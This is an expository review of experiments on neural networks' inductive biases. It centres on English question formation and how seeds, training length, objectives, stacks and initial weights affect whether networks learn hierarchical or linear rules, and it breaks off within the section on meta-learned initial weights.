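# Seed variance, training duration and confounds in experiments on neural networks' inductive biases

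## What an inductive bias experiment measures

A neural network learns a task from examples, but the examples don't determine how it should handle every new case. Its inductive bias is whatever else determines how it handles them. Researchers study this bias by training networks on data that two or more rules fit equally well, then testing them on cases where the rules give different answers. Linguists and cognitive scientists use such experiments to study how much must be built into a learner for it to acquire a language. Engineers want to know which kind of network will extrapolate the way they need. Both groups tend to report the outcome as a fact about a type of network, for instance that transformers (the design behind today's large language models) follow word order rather than sentence structure. Several such findings changed when other researchers reran the experiment with more random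 seeds, longer training or differently composed data.

### Why examples leave the rule open

An inductive bias here is whatever, apart from the training data, makes a learner choose one generalization over another that fits the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote and then widen in a survey of the field. The term is neutral, and Mitchell argued that a learner without any bias cannot generalize at all, because the examples alone justify only a list of those examples, which predicts nothing about other cases. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) restates his argument.

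In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) train networks to recognize concepts over 16 objects, which differ in four two-valued features such as red or blue and square or triangular. If a learner has seen the correct labels of five objects, each of the other eleven could still be inside or outside the concept, so 2¹¹, or 2,048, different concepts fit the labels. After fifteen labels, two concepts still fit. English has no longest sentence, so a rule about sentences always has unseen cases, and more training data narrows the set of rules that fit without ever reducing it to one.

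### Two ways to ask a question

The most heavily used test case is English question formation. English turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb (a helper such as *does*, *don't* or *can*) to the front. Some statements have more than one auxiliary, and then a learner needs a rule for which one to move. The linear rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb, which means working out how the words group into phrases. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, illustrate the two with a walrus:

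| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move. | Does my walrus move? | Does my walrus move? |
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

The sentence about the dogs has two auxiliaries, but both rules pick *does* because the extra clause comes after the main verb. In the bottom row, the clause *who doesn't sing* is inside the subject, ahead of the main auxiliary, so the rules pick different auxiliaries. Sentences like this are called disambiguating examples. Linguists became interested in them because Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear such sentences but still learn the hierarchical rule.

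### The standard design

Most later work uses or adapts the data from *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), which were generated from a small artificial grammar with a 75-word vocabulary. The training set holds 100,000 examples. In half of them the network must turn a statement into a question, and in the other half it must copy the statement unchanged. A marker word at the end of the input indicates which task to do. The statements to be turned into questions have either no relative clause or one attached to the object, so both rules get every answer right. Researchers call such training data ambiguous.

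The copying half of the training data shows the network subjects that contain relative clauses. Without it, a network that failed on *My walrus who doesn't sing does move* might be failing only because that kind of sentence was unfamiliar. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, added copying for this reason, since a network without such exposure could reasonably infer that subjects never take relative clauses. Copying a sentence moves no auxiliary, so it provides no direct evidence for either rule. However, the term "ambiguous" applies only to the question half. The copied sentences carry information about how the language is built, and that information may favour one rule.

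After training, the network takes two tests. The in-distribution test uses new examples generated in the same way as the training data, and shows whether the network has learned the task. The out-of-distribution test, which most authors call the generalization set, has 10,000 questions of the kind left out of training, for which only the hierarchical rule gives the right answer. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on both tests, while one that follows the linear rule scores 100% on the in-distribution test and 0% on the generalization set.

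High in-distribution accuracy therefore doesn't show which rule a network has learned. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built the same kind of ambiguity into a task about parentheses. Their networks had to accept or reject strings. Every training string either had equally many opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or had neither property. The out-of-distribution test used strings like ")(", which have equal counts but aren't properly nested. All 270 of their transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution examples, but they split into groups that followed different rules on the new strings.

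Scores are seldom exactly 0% or 100%, partly because small networks garble their output. In the 2018 experiments, the best architecture produced the whole question correctly for only about 13% of the generalization set. Researchers therefore usually score only the first word, which is the auxiliary the network moved. In the 2020 study, McCoy and colleagues discarded sentences whose two auxiliaries were identical. They also discarded sentences where one auxiliary was singular and the other plural, so that a network could not succeed by matching the number of the subject. Finally, they checked that the first word was nearly always one of the sentence's two auxiliaries. Without that check, a low score would not necessarily mean that the network had followed the linear rule, because the simplest recurrent networks of 2018 often began the question with an auxiliary that was not in the input.

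McCoy and colleagues wrote that a model preferred one rule if it behaved more consistently with that rule than with the other. By that standard, 54% and 99% both count as a preference for the hierarchical rule, and their networks had medians at both levels. The choice of measure can also change which rule a model appears to prefer. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) found that on English question formation, the same ordinary transformer preferred the hierarchical rule when scored on the first word and the linear rule when scored on the whole sentence.

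### Runs and networks

A run is one complete training of one network. The random seed is the number that fixes the run's random elements, usually the initial weights and the order of the training examples. A hyperparameter is a setting that the experimenter picks before training, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (how much each update changes the weights). Early stopping ends a run when in-distribution accuracy or loss stops improving. The 2020 study trained each network for at least 30,000 batches of examples and stopped when three consecutive checks showed no improvement. Early stopping can miss structural grokking, a late shift to the hierarchical rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observed this shift long after in-distribution accuracy had levelled off, in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*.

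The networks are either recurrent networks or transformers. Recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time and store what they have read in a hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers that they update at each word. Simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs differ in how they control the update. Transformers instead use attention, which lets each position draw directly on the others without a running summary. Attention by itself ignores order, so transformers need an added signal for position.

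Recurrent networks and transformers can each be arranged in two ways. In an encoder-decoder network, the encoder reads the whole input and the decoder writes the output from the encoder's result. A decoder-only network treats input and output as one running text and predicts each word from the words before it. GPT and Claude are decoder-only models (*Transformers* lecture notes). The arrangement matters when papers compare "recurrent networks" with "transformers". DuSell and Cotterell's decoder-only recurrent networks failed the in-distribution test on every task, whereas most of McCoy and colleagues' recurrent encoder-decoders passed. DuSell and Cotterell attribute the difference to attention between decoder and encoder, but attention cannot fully explain it, since an LSTM without attention got 94% of the test sentences exactly right in McCoy and colleagues' 2020 study.

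### From runs to architectures

Each score in these experiments comes from a single run, but the published claim is usually about an architecture. The inference from "these runs learned rule A" to "this architecture is biased toward rule A" requires the result to hold when the seed changes and when training details unrelated to the architecture change.

The random seed alone can lead to a wrong conclusion about an architecture's inductive bias. In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks for each combination of architecture and dataset. Most of their LSTMs with attention scored low on the generalization set, but one was nearly perfect. If they had trained only that one, they would have reported the opposite result. They urged others to look at many initializations before judging an architecture.

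Training details can also confound these experiments. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), Das, Beneventano and colleagues trained image classifiers with the same architecture and dataset but varied the size of the random initial weights. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, although every version fitted more than 99.5% of the training images. The spread shrank to about four points with the Adam optimizer and vanished with a well-tuned version of gradient descent. They conclude that the bias observed in a trained network is the architecture's bias as filtered by the whole training procedure. Their experiment measured accuracy on photographs, not a choice between two rules, so it shows that the confound is possible but not how large it is in question formation. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive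 Biases* (2026) also lists optimizers and initialization, along with architecture, as places where a designer could build in a bias, and says that they are currently matched to data largely by trial and error.

A comparison between two architectures therefore supports a claim about architecture only if the following stay the same on both sides:

- the training data, including the mix of question and copying examples and the way the text is split into tokens
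- the training objective, meaning which of the words in an example count towards the error
- the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, batch size and regularization (penalties or noise that discourage overfitting)
- the scheme and scale of the initial weights
- the length of training and the method of choosing which saved version of the network to test
- the size of the networks and the effort spent on tuning each one
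- the test set, the scoring measure and the in-distribution accuracy that a run must reach to count

The number of seeds should match too, and it has to be large enough to show the spread.

Some items on the list cannot be identical. A learning rate that suits a recurrent network may train a transformer poorly, so tuning both with the same search can be fairer than giving them the same value. DuSell and Cotterell sized all their networks at about 200,000 parameters. For each architecture, they tried ten random hyperparameter settings in short runs, kept the one with the lowest validation loss and trained five full runs with it. Even so, their recurrent networks had three layers and their transformers five.

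The entry requirement in the last item can decide a result. McCoy and colleagues interpreted any architecture that scored above 50% on the in-distribution test, while DuSell and Cotterell reported in their main results only models with at least 90%. One of the two recurrent designs that generalized hierarchically on question formation in 2020, a GRU with one type of attention, had a median in-distribution accuracy of 77%, so the stricter requirement would have excluded it from the comparison.

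Researchers disagree about whether a network's preference for one rule over another comes mainly from its architecture, its training data, or the objective and the rest of the training procedure. McCoy and colleagues' 2020 results support the architecture view, since they concluded that only a network built around each sentence's correct parse tree showed a consistent hierarchical bias. Ahuja and colleagues' results point to the objective, since they found that transformers adopted the hierarchical rule consistently across tasks only when they had to predict every word of an example. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trace the hierarchical rule to the data, specifically to sentences with a clause inside the subject, which in question formation appear only in the copying half of the training data.

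## The view that architecture sets the preference

The case for architecture rests on comparing networks that differ only in architecture and train on the same examples of the same task. If one learns the hierarchical rule and the other the linear rule, the difference must come from the architecture. McCoy and colleagues argued this way in 2020, and took their results to suggest that "human-like syntactic generalization requires architectural syntactic structure". DuSell and Cotterell hold a milder version, in which the network does not need to be given parse trees. They write that hierarchical generalization "can emerge from surface forms alone", meaning plain sentences, if the network has a suitable design.

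### Chomsky's argument about children

The view goes back to Chomsky's reasoning about how children learn the hierarchical rule, known as the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Lasnik and Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, set it out in five steps:

1. Speakers acquire some piece of grammatical knowledge, here the hierarchical rule.
2. The sentences that children hear fit this rule but also fit others, such as the linear rule.
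3. Certain other sentences would tell the rules apart.
4. Children do not hear those sentences.
5. The knowledge therefore comes from something inside the learner.

They sympathize with the argument and summarize Chomsky's idea as "the basis for generalization must come from the learner, not from the world". Chomsky also held that part of what the learner contributes is specific to language.

The fourth step is the most disputed. Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, searched a corpus of Wall Street Journal articles and found a question that the linear rule gets wrong within the first 15 questions. They added that everyday sentences such as "If you don't need this, can I have it?" also count against the linear rule, because the first auxiliary is in the *if* clause and stays there. Newspaper articles differ from what toddlers hear, however, and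 Legate and Yang counted disambiguating questions in fewer than 0.1% of sentences in speech to children. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, found 0.22% in a corpus that approximates what a child hears and includes subtitles and simple stories as well as speech. Neither figure shows whether a child could learn the rule from so few examples.

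Defenders of the argument have two replies. One is that questions are only the textbook case. *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?* (2020) points to many other structural rules for which the crucial examples are vanishingly rare. The other reply concerns meaning and comes from *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011), by Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, including Chomsky. "Can eagles that fly eat?" can mean "Are eagles that fly able to eat?" but not "Do eagles that are able to fly eat?", although the second is also a sensible question. Hearing the sentence used correctly would not by itself teach a child that the second reading is impossible.

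In the network experiments, the fourth step is true by construction, because the experimenter has removed the disambiguating questions from the training data. The experiments can therefore show what sort of learner would arrive at the hierarchical rule without those questions, but not whether children's input lacks them.

The fifth step places the preference in the learner, which includes a network's initial weights, optimizer and stopping rule as well as its architecture. McCoy and colleagues took the narrower idea, that the architecture sets the preference, from *Rethinking Innateness*, a book by Jeffrey Elman and others. The book argued that innate biases in humans must take the form of constraints on how the brain is wired, since a genome is unlikely to spell out rules in symbols. A network's architecture is its nearest equivalent to that wiring.

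### Nine recurrent networks

McCoy and colleagues first varied two parts of a recurrent encoder-decoder that have no obvious connection to grammar. One was the recurrent unit, which updates the hidden state after each word. The other was attention, which lets the decoder look back at the encoder's states. With location-based attention, the decoder picks the position to look at without checking what is there, while with content-based attention it takes the content into account. Three units and three attention settings (counting none) make nine combinations. They trained each one 100 times with different seeds and scored the first word of the question. These are the median scores for the hierarchical rule:

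| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | failed the in-distribution test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

With location-based attention, GRUs and LSTMs favoured opposite rules, although engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. No single component explains the pattern, since switching from location-based to content-based attention moved simple recurrent networks towards the hierarchical rule and GRUs away from it. The networks in the top row showed almost no preference, moving the main auxiliary 43% of the time and the first auxiliary 45%.

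The authors had a hypothesis about the gap between GRUs and LSTMs. An LSTM updates its memory *c* at each word *t* by

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

where *g* is the new material, *f* scales the old memory and *i* scales the new. The network sets *f* and *i* separately. When both are near 1, the memory can keep growing with every word, so it can serve as a counter. A GRU has one gate, *z*, for both jobs:

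h_t = z_t · h_{t−1} + (1 − z_t) · h̃_t

The result is an average of the old memory *h* and the new material h̃, so it always stays between −1 and 1. The paper calls this squashing. A linear rule depends on the positions of words in the sentence, which a network can track by counting words, so a network that counts easily might learn the linear rule more easily.

To test this, the experiment swapped the feature between the two networks. The LSTM's two weights were rescaled to add up to 1, which is called squashing, and the GRU's squashing was removed by giving it a separate input gate. With location-based attention, squashing raised the LSTM's score from 5% to 43%, and removing it lowered the GRU's from 78% to 54%. This is the best evidence for the architecture view in the recurrent experiments, because changing one equation had the predicted effect in both networks. However, squashing explains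 only part of the gap. When both networks had it, the GRU still scored 35 points higher than the LSTM, and neither change moved a network to the other side of 50%. Removing the squashing also raised the GRU's in-distribution accuracy from 77% to 99%, so the two versions of the GRU differed in how well they had learned the task as well as in the rule they followed.

Results varied widely between seeds. Simple recurrent networks with content-based attention had a median of 64% but ranged from 17% to 90%. McCoy and colleagues reported this themselves, and added that the learning rate and hidden state size also seemed to affect which rule a network followed. They left both for future work because they could not interpret the effects systematically.

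They then tested the same architectures on tense reinflection, in which the network turns a past-tense sentence into the present tense. Given "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule produces *swims*, because the subject is *zebra*. The linear rule makes the verb agree with the most recent noun and produces *swim*. Every sequential network that learned the task followed the linear rule, and none scored above 4% for the hierarchical one. The GRU with location-based attention scored 78% on questions but 0% on tense. They concluded that a general bias towards hierarchy had not led it to the right auxiliary, and they would attribute such a bias to an architecture only if it generalized hierarchically on both tasks.

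### Networks built around trees

The ordered-neurons LSTM, or ON-LSTM, is one design that aims at hierarchy. Its memory values stand in a fixed order, and no value may change more than those before it. Some values therefore persist through long stretches of a sentence while others change quickly, which roughly mimics long phrases that contain shorter ones. The network must learn the phrases without being given parse trees. It produced 93% of the in-distribution sentences correctly but scored only 5% on the generalization set, the same as an ordinary LSTM with location-based attention.

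McCoy and colleagues then tried networks that receive the correct parse tree. The tree-structured encoder merges the vectors for neighbouring words into one vector for their phrase, and continues up the tree until one vector represents the whole sentence. The tree-structured decoder works in reverse, splitting one vector into two until it reaches individual words. The network with both parts had a median of 99% on questions and 94% on tense reinflection, and was the only one to meet the researchers' standard. It also got 69% of the generalization questions entirely right, while every other network was close to 0%. A tree-structured encoder with an ordinary decoder scored 13% on questions. An ordinary encoder with a tree-structured decoder scored 90%, but it failed the in-distribution test completely.

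Such a network can learn the linear rule just as well as the hierarchical one. When trained on examples that clearly followed the linear rule, it reached 100% first-word accuracy. Two other experiments tested the tree-shaped computation and the correct parse separately. When trees that always branch to the right replaced the correct parses, the score fell to 5% on questions and 7% on tense. An ordinary GRU given the correct parse as brackets in the text scored 35% on questions and 0% on tense. The paper concludes that a network needs the correct structure and needs its computation to follow that structure.

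The bracket experiment matters because the tree network had an advantage in information as well as in design. It received the correct parse of every sentence, including, as DuSell and Cotterell point out, the sentence it had to produce. The experiment only partly rules out this extra information as an explanation. The brackets made the sentences longer and the task harder, so the experiment had to allow longer training before stopping, and brackets alone raised the question score from 1% to 35%.

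Transformers that infer their own trees have done no better than the ON-LSTM. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, tested a transformer in which each word attends mainly to words in the same inferred phrase, and phrases grow from layer to layer. The networks had to detect agreement errors, as in "the dogs that chase the cat runs", after training on 2,400 sentences that fitted both rules. Over ten seeds, the tree design's F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, averaged 66.1 on the disambiguating sentences, against 67.4 for an ordinary transformer.

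Ginn also pretrained the tree design on a large amount of English text and inspected the phrases it inferred. The model treated a relative clause as a single phrase in only about one parse in twenty, and from the fourth layer up it behaved essentially like an ordinary transformer. Training therefore left the tree mechanism almost inactive. The study covers one English construction, and other designs might use their trees more.

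In a test on more natural language, Yang and colleagues trained transformers on 10 million words, mostly transcribed speech. The version in which parse trees from an automatic parser steered the attention did consistently best on broad tests of English grammar. The differences were smaller and less consistent on the constructions that linguists cite in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments, although question formation did improve. Yang and colleagues used three seeds and one fixed set of hyperparameters, and they warn that other settings or other ways of building in structure might give a different pattern.

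### Adding a stack

DuSell and Cotterell studied the question in November 2025 with a less demanding design. A stack is a pile in which one can add an item to the top (push) or remove the top item (pop). Parsers use stacks to keep track of unfinished phrases. In "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", a parser could push a note when the relative clause opens and pop it when the clause closes. The note would be on top of the stack at *doesn't* and gone by *does*, so the parser could tell that *does* belongs to the main clause.

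Push and pop are all-or-nothing, but neural networks learn by small adjustments to continuous quantities. A differentiable stack therefore carries out every operation partially. At each word the network produces weights, for example 70% push, 20% leave alone and 10% pop. The program computes the stack that each operation would produce, averages the three in those proportions and returns the top item to the network. A slight change in the weights slightly changes this item, so training can improve the weights without labels marking where phrases begin and end. This simple design is called a superposition stack. A nondeterministic stack follows many possible sequences of pushes and pops at once, with a weight for each, so the network can represent several analyses of a sentence while processing it.

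DuSell and Cotterell put these stacks in place of ordinary attention in one or two of a transformer's five layers. Each design got the same search over ten settings, which were combinations of learning rate and batch size, and then five full runs. Their scores are the probability that a network assigns to an output, averaged over the test sentences. On English questions the means were:

| Transformer | Whole sentence, hierarchical | Whole sentence, linear | First word, hierarchical |
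|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5% | 11.2% | 64.5% |
| One superposition stack | 3.9% | 20.2% | 32.5% |
| Two superposition stacks | 16.1% | 22.2% | 69.7% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 31.8% | 1.8% | 73.2% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19.1% | 6.7% | 86.2% |

The main result is the 32% in the fourth row, since earlier networks without parse trees had typically got none of these questions entirely right. In the top row, the plain transformer favours the linear rule by about twenty to one when judged by whole sentences, but the same five runs favour the hierarchical rule by nearly two to one when judged by the first word. To produce a correct sentence, the network must also omit the moved auxiliary later in the sentence and copy everything else. On average, the plain transformer gave 88% of its probability to sentences that follow neither rule exactly.

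The gain in whole-sentence accuracy is large compared with the spread across runs, which had a standard deviation of 19 points for one nondeterministic stack and 1 point for the plain transformer. The gain in first-word accuracy is much less certain, because it is about 9 points and the standard deviations are 15 and 25.

The main comparison covers three other tasks and leaves out a German passive task, whose design the paper reports to be flawed. The scores below measure agreement with the hierarchical rule on the part of the output where the rules differ, which is the first word for questions, the main verb for tense and the new subject for passives. They are given with standard deviations over five runs.

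| Task | Plain transformer | One nondeterministic stack | Two nondeterministic stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 65% ± 25 | 73% ± 15 | 86% ± 17 |
| German questions | 87% ± 26 | 100% ± 0 | 98% ± 4 |
| Tense reinflection | 15% ± 15 | 48% ± 15 | 17% ± 12 |
| English passives | 53% ± 34 | 61% ± 46 | 57% ± 38 |

Stacks fail most clearly on tense. Adding one nondeterministic stack brought the network close to an even split, but every transformer still favoured the linear rule, and a second stack undid the improvement. Those results come from a version of the task in which every verb takes a form of *do*. On McCoy and colleagues' original version, the transformer scored 6% with one nondeterministic stack and 9% without it. By the 2020 standard, which required the hierarchical rule on both questions and tense, no stack-augmented network has a general hierarchical bias. DuSell and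 Cotterell claim only that these networks tend towards hierarchical rules more often than standard ones, and they say that stacks are no silver bullet.

### What the conclusion depends on

Anyone who attributes the preference to the architecture has to assume that the preference would persist if the experimental conditions changed.

One assumption behind this view is that a network has settled on its rule by the time training stops. Both studies used early stopping, with a validation set as ambiguous as the training data. If some architectures reach the hierarchical rule later than others, early stopping would make a difference in speed look like a difference in preference. Petty and Frank concluded in 2021 that transformers generalize linearly, but Murty and colleagues later got transformers to learn the hierarchical rule by training them much longer. DuSell and Cotterell report that later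 study's first-word scores as about 34% with ordinary stopping and about 92% after prolonged training. This gap, within one architecture, is wider than the gap between the best and worst of DuSell and Cotterell's own five transformer designs.

The two studies tuned their networks differently, and each method relies on its own assumption. McCoy and colleagues gave every architecture the same learning rate, batch size and hidden-state size, which is fair only if those values suit all of them about equally. In their defence, they found no setting that made a network without trees hierarchical on both tasks, though their search was limited. DuSell and Cotterell instead gave each design the same search. But the validation examples fit both rules, so validation loss does not directly show which rule a setting leads to. If the learning rate influences the rule, as McCoy and colleagues suspected,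 which ten settings are drawn partly determines the outcome. AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights during training, generally weakened the hierarchical preference.

The last assumption concerns the data. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reviews factors found to drive hierarchical generalization in language models. These include the amount of disambiguating evidence, the depth of nested clauses, the training objective, the length of training and access to images, none of which is a feature of the architecture. In the 2020 study, McCoy and colleagues trained a GRU without attention on both tasks together, using ambiguous tense examples and question examples that clearly followed the hierarchical rule. Its score on tense rose only from 4% to 17%. When they also added auxiliaries to the tense sentences, so that the two tasks used similar wording,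 the score rose to 99%. They suspected that the network had learned subject-verb agreement from the question data rather than a general lesson about hierarchy. Either way, changing the data raised the score as much as replacing the GRU with a tree-structured network had.

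## The view that the training set-up sets the preference

Petty and Frank's transformers learned the linear rule, and Murty and colleagues' learned the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues noticed that the two sets of transformers differed in what they were trained to predict as well as in how long they were trained. Petty and Frank trained theirs to produce the question from the statement, as McCoy and colleagues had done with recurrent networks. Murty and colleagues trained theirs to predict every word of the statement and then every word of the question. If changing what a network has to predict can change the rule it learns, then some of the effects that researchers credited to architecture came from the training objective. A similar doubt applies to the initial weights, which were set at random in most of these experiments.

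### Five objectives

Ahuja and colleagues illustrate the objectives with a statement and its question, joined into a sequence of 21 tokens (words, punctuation marks and a marker that calls for a question). Tokens 1 to 11 are "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait", the full stop and the marker. Tokens 12 to 21 are "does my walrus move the dogs that do wait" and the question mark. Let s_i be the i-th token and p the probability that the network gives it. The language-modelling loss is

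−Σ (i = 1 to 21) log p(s_i | s_1, …, s_{i−1})

and the sequence-to-sequence loss is

−Σ (i = 12 to 21) log p(s_i | s_1, …, s_{i−1})

Each term is large when the network gives a low probability to the next token. Both sums include token 12, the auxiliary on which the two rules can disagree. The second sum leaves out the first eleven terms, so predicting the statement badly does not increase it.

The other three objectives also leave the statement out of the loss. Prefix language modelling uses the second loss, but with a decoder-only network instead of an encoder-decoder. In sequence classification, the network reads the statement and picks which of four auxiliaries should start the question. In cloze completion, it fills in blanks where the question has, or might have had, an auxiliary.

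The experiment covered English questions, German questions, passives, tense reinflection and a new task called simple agreement, in which the network chooses the verb form in a single present-tense sentence. Each workable combination of objective and task ran with five seeds for a fixed 300,000 steps (200,000 for simple agreement), without early stopping.

Nearly all combinations scored close to 100% on the in-distribution test. Only language modelling scored high on the generalization sets of all five tasks. It averaged roughly 75% on English questions and on tense reinflection, and about 100% on German questions and passives. Some of its runs reached 100% on every task.

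Two other combinations did well: prefix language modelling on passives and sequence-to-sequence training on tense. The authors doubt that the tense result reflects the hierarchical rule. In that dataset the main verb's subject is always the first noun, so a network can get every main verb right by making it agree with the first noun. They trained simple classifiers to identify word categories, such as singular noun, from the networks' internal states. The classifiers reached 99% accuracy on the language model and 50% on the sequence-to-sequence model.

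The cleanest comparison is between language modelling and prefix language modelling, which used the same decoder-only design and data and differed only in whether the first eleven terms counted towards the loss. The sequence-to-sequence networks had a separate encoder and 25 million parameters instead of 18 million, so comparing them with the other two changes the architecture as well as the objective.

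Ahuja and colleagues then trained two-layer GRUs on English questions with both objectives. The GRUs generalized hierarchically as language models but not as sequence-to-sequence models. McCoy and colleagues' 2020 networks all had the sequence-to-sequence objective, so the 1% score of their GRU without attention applies to GRUs trained that way and may not hold for GRUs in general. This evidence covers one recurrent design on one task. DuSell and Cotterell also trained recurrent networks as language models, but those networks failed the in-distribution test, so they can't confirm Ahuja and colleagues' result.

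### How far the objective explains the result

Ahuja and colleagues tested whether changing the network's size would help the objectives that did worse than language modelling. They varied the depth from 2 to 16 layers, the number of attention heads per layer from 2 to 32 and the width from 64 to 1,024, one at a time. On English questions, none of these settings brought another objective up to language modelling's 76% average. The closest was prefix language modelling with 12 layers, which averaged 60%. Three of its five seeds generalized perfectly, so the other two must have scored about zero.

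This exception matters more than the averages suggest, because with five seeds the gap between 60% and 76% is too small to establish that one objective is better. On German questions and passives, prefix language modelling also matched language modelling at some settings, typically with deeper networks. The first eleven terms are therefore not always necessary. The paper suggests that predicting the output token by token, with each token in the sequence depending only on those before it, may sometimes be enough. The prefix models did worse when they could read the statement in both directions.

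The sweep covered only the four other objectives. Ahuja and colleagues did not explore how depth affects language models, although they cite Murty and colleagues' finding that deeper models often fail to generalize hierarchically. Depth is part of the architecture, so it can matter even when the objective stays the same.

Why would predicting the statement favour the hierarchical rule? The linear rule looks simpler if the only problem is choosing an auxiliary. Ahuja and colleagues propose that it stops being simpler when the network has to model every word, because a grammar based on phrases describes whole sentences more compactly. They tested this on simple agreement by writing a hierarchical grammar and a word-order grammar for the same 120 sentence types. The hierarchical one needed 38 rules and the other 63. They scored each grammar by

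p(grammar | data) ∝ p(data | grammar) · p(grammar)

where the last factor is smaller for larger grammars. The logarithm of the score was −1,006 for the hierarchical grammar and −1,235 for the other, so the hierarchical grammar won by a wide margin. It fitted the data slightly worse but was much simpler. Language models trained on these sentences got nearly all main verbs right on the generalization set.

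With only 12 sentence types, a crude grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other scored best. Language models trained on those 12 types got about 50% of the main verbs right, which shows no preference. The explanation therefore fits both datasets, but it implies that the effect of the objective depends on how varied the data are. Two datasets from one task can show little more than a correlation, and the authors don't claim that the networks represent such grammars internally.

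### Both rules in one network

A network's score shows which rule dominates its output, but the network may contain the other rule as well. Ahuja and colleagues looked for both by pruning attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that each compute their own pattern of attention. Their question-formation networks had 48 of them. The method attaches a gate to every head, freezes the network's weights and trains only the gates, with a penalty for each head that stays on. The heads left on form a sub-network of the original. They pruned each network in three ways:

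- to keep its performance on the ambiguous training data
- to answer 100 disambiguating questions by the hierarchical rule
- to do well on the training data and badly on those 100 questions

They applied all three pruning methods to a language model that was 15,000 steps into training and scored 30% on the generalization set. Pruning on the training data removed about 80% of the heads and left a sub-network that scored 23%. Pruning for the hierarchical rule produced one that scored 100%. The last method produced one that scored 0% but still got every in-distribution example right, as the linear rule does.

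When they repeated this throughout training, the linear sub-network appeared at about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one at about 9,000. At that point the whole network scored only 5%, so a network could score low even after learning something hierarchical. They could still find both sub-networks for most of the remaining training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. When they added disambiguating examples to the training data, they no longer found the linear sub-network.

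These results favour the set-up view, because they suggest that an architecture can acquire both rules and that other factors decide which one prevails. However, the second kind of pruning uses the answers to 100 questions that the network never saw in training, so the search might have assembled the rule instead of finding it. The same search failed on networks with random weights, so it cannot build the rule from just any network. It is also unclear why pruning found neither sub-network in networks with one head per layer, which averaged about 70% on the generalization set, compared with 60% for networks with four heads. The pruned networks were all language models. If sequence-to-sequence transformers also contained a hierarchical sub-network, the objective would affect which rule prevails but not whether the network learns the hierarchical one.

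### Where the weights start

The second part of the set-up view concerns the initial weights. Bencomo and colleagues asked whether well-chosen starting weights could give very different architectures the same inductive bias. They found such weights by meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it becomes quick to learn new ones of the same kind. Their version, Meta-SGD, works as follows:

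1. Start with weights θ and a separate step size α for each weight.
2. Take one small task, for example a concept with a few labelled objects, and make a single update, θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ). The symbol ⊙ means that each weight's gradient is multiplied by its own step size.
3. Measure the error of the updated weights, L_test(θ′), on other examples of the same task.
4. Adjust θ and α to reduce this error on average across tasks, and repeat.

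Bencomo and colleagues tested multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer), convolutional networks (CNNs, which scan an image with small filters), LSTMs and transformers. For each architecture, they tried 16 combinations of depth and width, kept the one that did best on held-out tasks and repeated the procedure with ten seeds, for 430 meta-trained models in all. For comparison, they trained the selected networks from random weights for up to 200 steps.

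Two of their tasks were concept learning with the 16 objects described earlier, and Omniglot, in which a network sorts handwritten characters into 20 classes after five examples of each. These are the accuracies for concepts shown as images, with five labelled objects, and for Omniglot:

| Architecture | Concepts, random start | Concepts, meta-learned start | Omniglot, random start | Omniglot, meta-learned start |
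|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 63.5% | 82.3% | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| CNN | 71.7% | 84.2% | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | 71.5% | 84.9% | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 71.6% | 85.8% | 11.9% | 89.6% |

On concepts, the gap between the best and worst architectures fell from about 8 points to 3.5, and to about 1 with ten or more labels. On Omniglot, the gap did not shrink (it went from 65 points to 69) because the LSTM stayed far behind. Among the other three architectures, it fell from 62 points to 20.

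In the third task, modular arithmetic, networks had to infer a function such as "the remainder after dividing by 7" from noisy examples. Bencomo and colleagues meta-trained on odd divisors and tested on even ones. With 20 examples given as images, errors after ten steps ranged from 8.8 (transformer) to 35.4 (CNN) when networks started from random weights, and from 0.9 (LSTM) to 2.5 (transformer) when they started from meta-learned weights. The gap between the best and worst architectures shrank from 26.6 to 1.6, but the worst still had almost three times the error of the best, and the transformer had gone from best to worst.

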